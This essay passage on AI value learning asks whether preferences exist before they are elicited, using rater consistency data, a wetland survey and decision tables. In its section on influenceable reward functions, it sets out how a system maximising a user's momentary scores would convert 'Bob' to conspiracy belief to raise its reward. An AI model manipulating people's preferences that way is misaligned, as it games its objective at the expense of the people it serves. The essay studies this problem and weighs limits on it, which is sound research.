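The learner may still miss some biases that affect every framing. But those biases also affect the average across framings, so this objection gives no reason to prefer averaging. It does count against calling a robust preference a true one, or letting a system act on it without a way to correct it later.

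### Whose answers are left

A developer could apply the procedure crudely by keeping only the most consistent raters, but this might change the moral views the system learns. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Background characteristics such as age, education and politics explained little of the difference in consistency, so filtering may not remove any particular demographic group, but it would remove many of the more permissive judgments.

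According to the paper's summary, filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts, but the appendix gives a smaller effect. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and took a majority vote on whether each of the 150 prompts was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half reversed 17 verdicts, or about 11%, and drawing from the less consistent half reversed 11 verdicts. The published figure seems to combine the two, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

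Even 11% is hard to interpret. Nearly two thirds of the prompts came from the middle of the intended harm scale, where a small change can reverse a majority, and a random half of the raters might also have reversed some verdicts. The consistency measure compares how much a person's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random groups of prompts, so it doesn't test framing. Someone who distinguishes mild from serious privacy violations can look less consistent than someone who condemns them all equally. The researchers didn't train reward models on the filtered ratings, and they leave open whether doing so would improve the models.

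A better approach is to set aside unsettled comparisons rather than the raters who made them. A rater who changes her mind about software security may still have firm views about cruelty to animals, and there is no reason to discard those.

This still leaves a problem when developers combine many people's answers. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call a request harmful under every wording, 25 call it harmless under every wording, and 35 change their answer. Counting only the 65 consistent raters gives a 62% majority for "harmful". But if the other 35 all lean toward "harmless", 60 of the 100 would call it harmless. Giving each of those 35 half a vote on each side would count everyone equally, but it assumes that they are evenly split. Developers who need a single label have to choose some rule for these raters, and publishing all three numbers would let others see how much the label depends on that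 rule.

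## Whether anything is worth tracking if no preference exists beforehand

A county council has an AI system ask residents what preserving a nearby wetland is worth to them. One resident, who has never thought about the wetland in dollars, says $5 under one wording of the question and $40 under another. If the anti-realist is right that nothing about her settles a figure, then neither answer is a mistake, and the system has no earlier preference to discover on this question. But that leaves it with nothing worth tracking only if step 5 of the argument is also true, that is, if an earlier preference is the only target a value learner could have.

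Step 5 doesn't follow from the definition of value learning, because what an AI system should pursue need not be a preference. A doctor who asks where it hurts learns from what the patient says, but she is looking for the injury. To defend step 5, one would have to hold that an outcome is worth pursuing only because somebody already prefers it. Anti-realism about preferences doesn't include that view, and it leaves open whether there are facts about which houses will flood or who lied to the resident.

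A preference that didn't exist on Monday may exist by Wednesday. The woman christening a ship can't get its name wrong, because she is the one giving it, but a newspaper can get it wrong the next morning. Similarly, if the resident settles on $20 and keeps to it, a system that records $40 has made an error. A system could therefore aim at whatever preference the resident ends up with, but it may also influence what that preference is.

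### What else the system could track

The comparison of survey designers to architects comes from Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1993), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*. They think people often have strong feelings and beliefs about things that no market sells, but don't hold them as numbers, let alone as sums of money. Asking for a price straight away therefore demands too much. Gregory and colleagues want the survey to work as a kind of tutorial, which builds the figure as it asks for it. They borrow their method of combining people's values from decision analysis. The resident might score two plans, and weight what matters to her, like this:

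| | Weight | Preserve all of it | Preserve half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 50% | 90 | 50 |
| Flood protection | 30% | 60 | 50 |
| Low cost | 20% | 20 | 70 |
| Weighted total | | 67 | 54 |

With weights of 30%, 30% and 40%, preserving half would win by 58 to 53. If nothing fixes her weights, then her choice of plan wasn't fixed beforehand either. But the survey can still contain errors that someone could discover. For example, the flood scores may come from an old map, or the survey may count birds twice, once as wildlife and once as scenery. Similarly, even if a pitch is nothing until the umpire calls it, as in the story Slovic retells, the league can find out whether he was watching or had taken a bribe.

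Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the system to learn what goes into the table. They describe a decision in three stages. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs those judgments against one another, and then acts. The weighing depends on the context and may leave some options unranked. So the resident can firmly believe that the wetland is beautiful and that floods are dangerous, yet have no ranking of the two plans until somebody asks for one. A learner could be wrong about whether the resident holds those two beliefs.

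Someone who shares Chater's doubts will say that people make up their reasons too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow that reasons may not usually cause people to act. They reply that reasons can still justify an action, so a system could learn which justifications people accept.

They also propose that a system follow standards that suit its job and are negotiated by the people it affects, rather than any one person's preferences. In their view, chatbot training already works roughly like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters usually judge whether a response is truthful, is harmless, or follows the instructions, rather than saying what they would most like to have. A rater with no preference between two answers about a medicine can still notice that one of them recommends ten times the safe dose. For a general-purpose assistant, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest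 the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know which of two incomparable options is better and helps the person make an informed choice.

Sugden's proposal to judge an economy by people's opportunities doesn't require them to have preferences beforehand either. If two tickets for the same train cost the same and only one is refundable, the refundable one gives a traveler every option the other does, plus the option of a refund. An assistant can establish this without knowing whether she wants to travel, and it can also get it wrong, for instance by overlooking the refund deadline.

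Kanwal and Tran would track what the interaction does to the person. Their system tries to improve her well-being, which it has to estimate, but only within five limits. It should not:

- set her short-term wants against her longer-term values
- leave her with a history that she would reject on looking back
- move her preferences too far or too fast
- make her factual beliefs less accurate
- close off her options while it is unsure what she wants

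The third limit requires a baseline, such as how her preferences would have developed without the system or, in education, with a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran add up the distance between her actual preferences and the baseline over time, and cap both the total and the distance at any one moment. This seems to assume that she has preferences to move, but they say that where nobody can observe preferences directly, one can compare how people would act in a fixed situation. An anti-realist can accept that comparison. Suppose the county randomly assigns residents to use the system or not, then asks everyone the same question in the same words. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second favor the cheaper plan, the system has moved the answers by 30 points, whether or not any preferences underlie them.

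### Satisfying the answers that the system produced

A system that helps people form preferences can steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the council rewards it for residents' satisfaction, it could persuade them to favor preserving half the wetland and then deliver that, so everyone would get what they said they wanted.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of this objection. In its model, a person has a different reward function in each state of mind, and the system's actions can change her state. Her reward function is whatever a learning method would infer about her evaluations if applied to her in that state. The problem therefore arises even if her answers reflect no underlying preference.

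In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he scores being left alone at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Once the system has turned him into a believer, he scores being left alone at −100 and seeing more theories at 100. The system adds up Bob's scores, taking each one from his state of mind at the time. Over n rounds the totals are:

leave him alone: 10n

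show him theories every time: −100 + 100(n − 1) = 100n − 200

Leaving him alone scores higher over two rounds (20 to 0), but showing him the theories scores higher over three (100 to 30). Any system that plans at least three rounds ahead will therefore convert him, even though he objected at the start.

Converting Bob scored badly in the first round because he already had a preference. If he had had no view about conspiracy theories, and the system had recorded this as a score of 0 for either action, leaving him alone would score 0 in total. Converting him would score 100(n − 1) over n rounds, so it would be the better choice from the second round on. Such a system therefore has an even stronger incentive to give people a preference when they don't already have one.

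Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and can't return to the first. If a person's average score per round can be higher after the change than the system could ever achieve without changing her, a system that plans far enough ahead will change her. Limiting the system to planning two rounds ahead would protect Bob, but a short limit doesn't always help. Such a system could still favor clickbait, which benefits it at once and loses users' trust only later.

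Another response is to change which of Bob's scores count:

| Scores that count | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's scores at each moment | converts him if it plans three or more rounds ahead |
| Bob's scores at the end | converts him even if there is only one round |
| Bob's scores at the start | leaves him alone, but keeps him a believer if he began as one |
| Bob's scores in every possible state, none of which may come out worse than if the system did nothing | does nothing |

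Carroll and colleagues compared eight such rules, including these four, and found that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. Kanwal and Tran similarly object that the last of the four would often recommend doing nothing.

The same scores fit Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise, but after exercising she is glad it did. Many people would find nudging Diana more acceptable than converting Bob, though Carroll and colleagues point out that nudging her could be paternalistic. A rule that uses only the scores must treat the two cases the same way.

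Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing the system's reason to steer people. Their system would rank one outcome above another only when both involve the same sequence of requests. The county's system could then prefer a well-run plan for half the wetland to a badly run one, and likewise for the whole wetland, but it would have no preference about which plan residents ask for. They admit it is unclear how to build this at scale. Their approach also wouldn't prevent accidental influence, since the system still has to mention one plan first.

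### Whether an anti-realist can object

If the system correctly predicts all of Bob's answers, including those it caused, a full anti-realist can't say it was wrong about what he prefers and has to object to it on other grounds.

He might ask whether Bob endorses the change. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement from the person's final state of mind, when Bob is delighted. The earlier Bob would have been appalled, and a later Bob might be too if he learned how the system had influenced him. Someone who thinks Bob has lasting values can look for the verdict that best fits those values, but a full anti-realist sees only three answers under three frames.

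Limits on the process are more useful to him, because some of them don't depend on what Bob says. If the theories are false, the system has made Bob's beliefs less accurate, which Kanwal and Tran's fourth limit forbids. A trainer can nudge Diana without telling her anything false. This limit can therefore separate two cases that the scores could not, because it considers the accuracy of a person's beliefs, which the scores left out.

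It wouldn't stop the county's system from swaying residents with true statements, selected and ordered to favor the cheaper plan. To prevent that, the county would need to limit how far the system may move people's answers, and somebody would have to choose the limit and the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say their own limits are "not uniquely correct". They add that doing nothing is a poor baseline when a person's preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, because protecting her agency may then require intervention.

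An anti-realist can also object that the influence does harm. If preserving only half the wetland lets 300 houses flood, their owners are worse off even if they praised the plan. He can't make this objection if he thinks well-being is only getting what one prefers. Kanwal and Tran count both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences as well-being, so he could keep the objective part of their account. Framing also affects surveys of well-being, but it can change how much pain people report without changing how much they feel.

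### Preferences about one's own preferences

Some of these alternatives still rely on preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people evaluate changes in their own reward functions, so that Bob could say in advance that he doesn't want to become a believer. This is a preference about his preferences, and framing could sway it like any other preference. An assistant might describe the same conversation as "help thinking this through" or as "an attempt to influence what you want", and more people would probably agree to the first.

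Timing can also matter. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Like Joe's regrets about the cake, her view of which instruction should prevail may depend on whether she is hungry.

This is not a serious problem for someone who is an anti-realist only about the dollar value of the wetland. He can hold that residents have no such value in mind but do prefer not to be lied to, and he can test for that preference under several wordings. If residents express it under all of them, the council has a robust preference to guide how its system asks about the wetland. A full anti-realist would have to justify the ban on lying differently, such as by the harm that lies do.

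Comparing opportunities doesn't require preferences as long as one set of options contains the other. But a refundable ticket on a slow train and a non-refundable ticket on a fast one each offer something the other doesn't. To say which opportunity is more valuable, the assistant would need to know how much the traveler cares about speed and about being able to cancel, or use somebody else's view of what matters. Counting options also doesn't reveal influence, because an assistant could list every train and still steer her by putting one at the top.

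Negotiated standards raise the same issue when nobody has negotiated them yet. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems sometimes follow rules that people *would* agree to. What people would agree to may depend on who speaks first and how they word the proposal, so a learner trying to predict the agreement may have several possible ones to choose from.

An agreement people have already made is easier to track. A town council's choice of a speed limit may depend a good deal on the wording of the motion, and perhaps no councillor had a figure in mind before the meeting. But once the limit is 30, a driver who thinks it is 40 is wrong. Residents can also argue that 30 is too high because children cross the road there, without finding out what anyone preferred before the vote.
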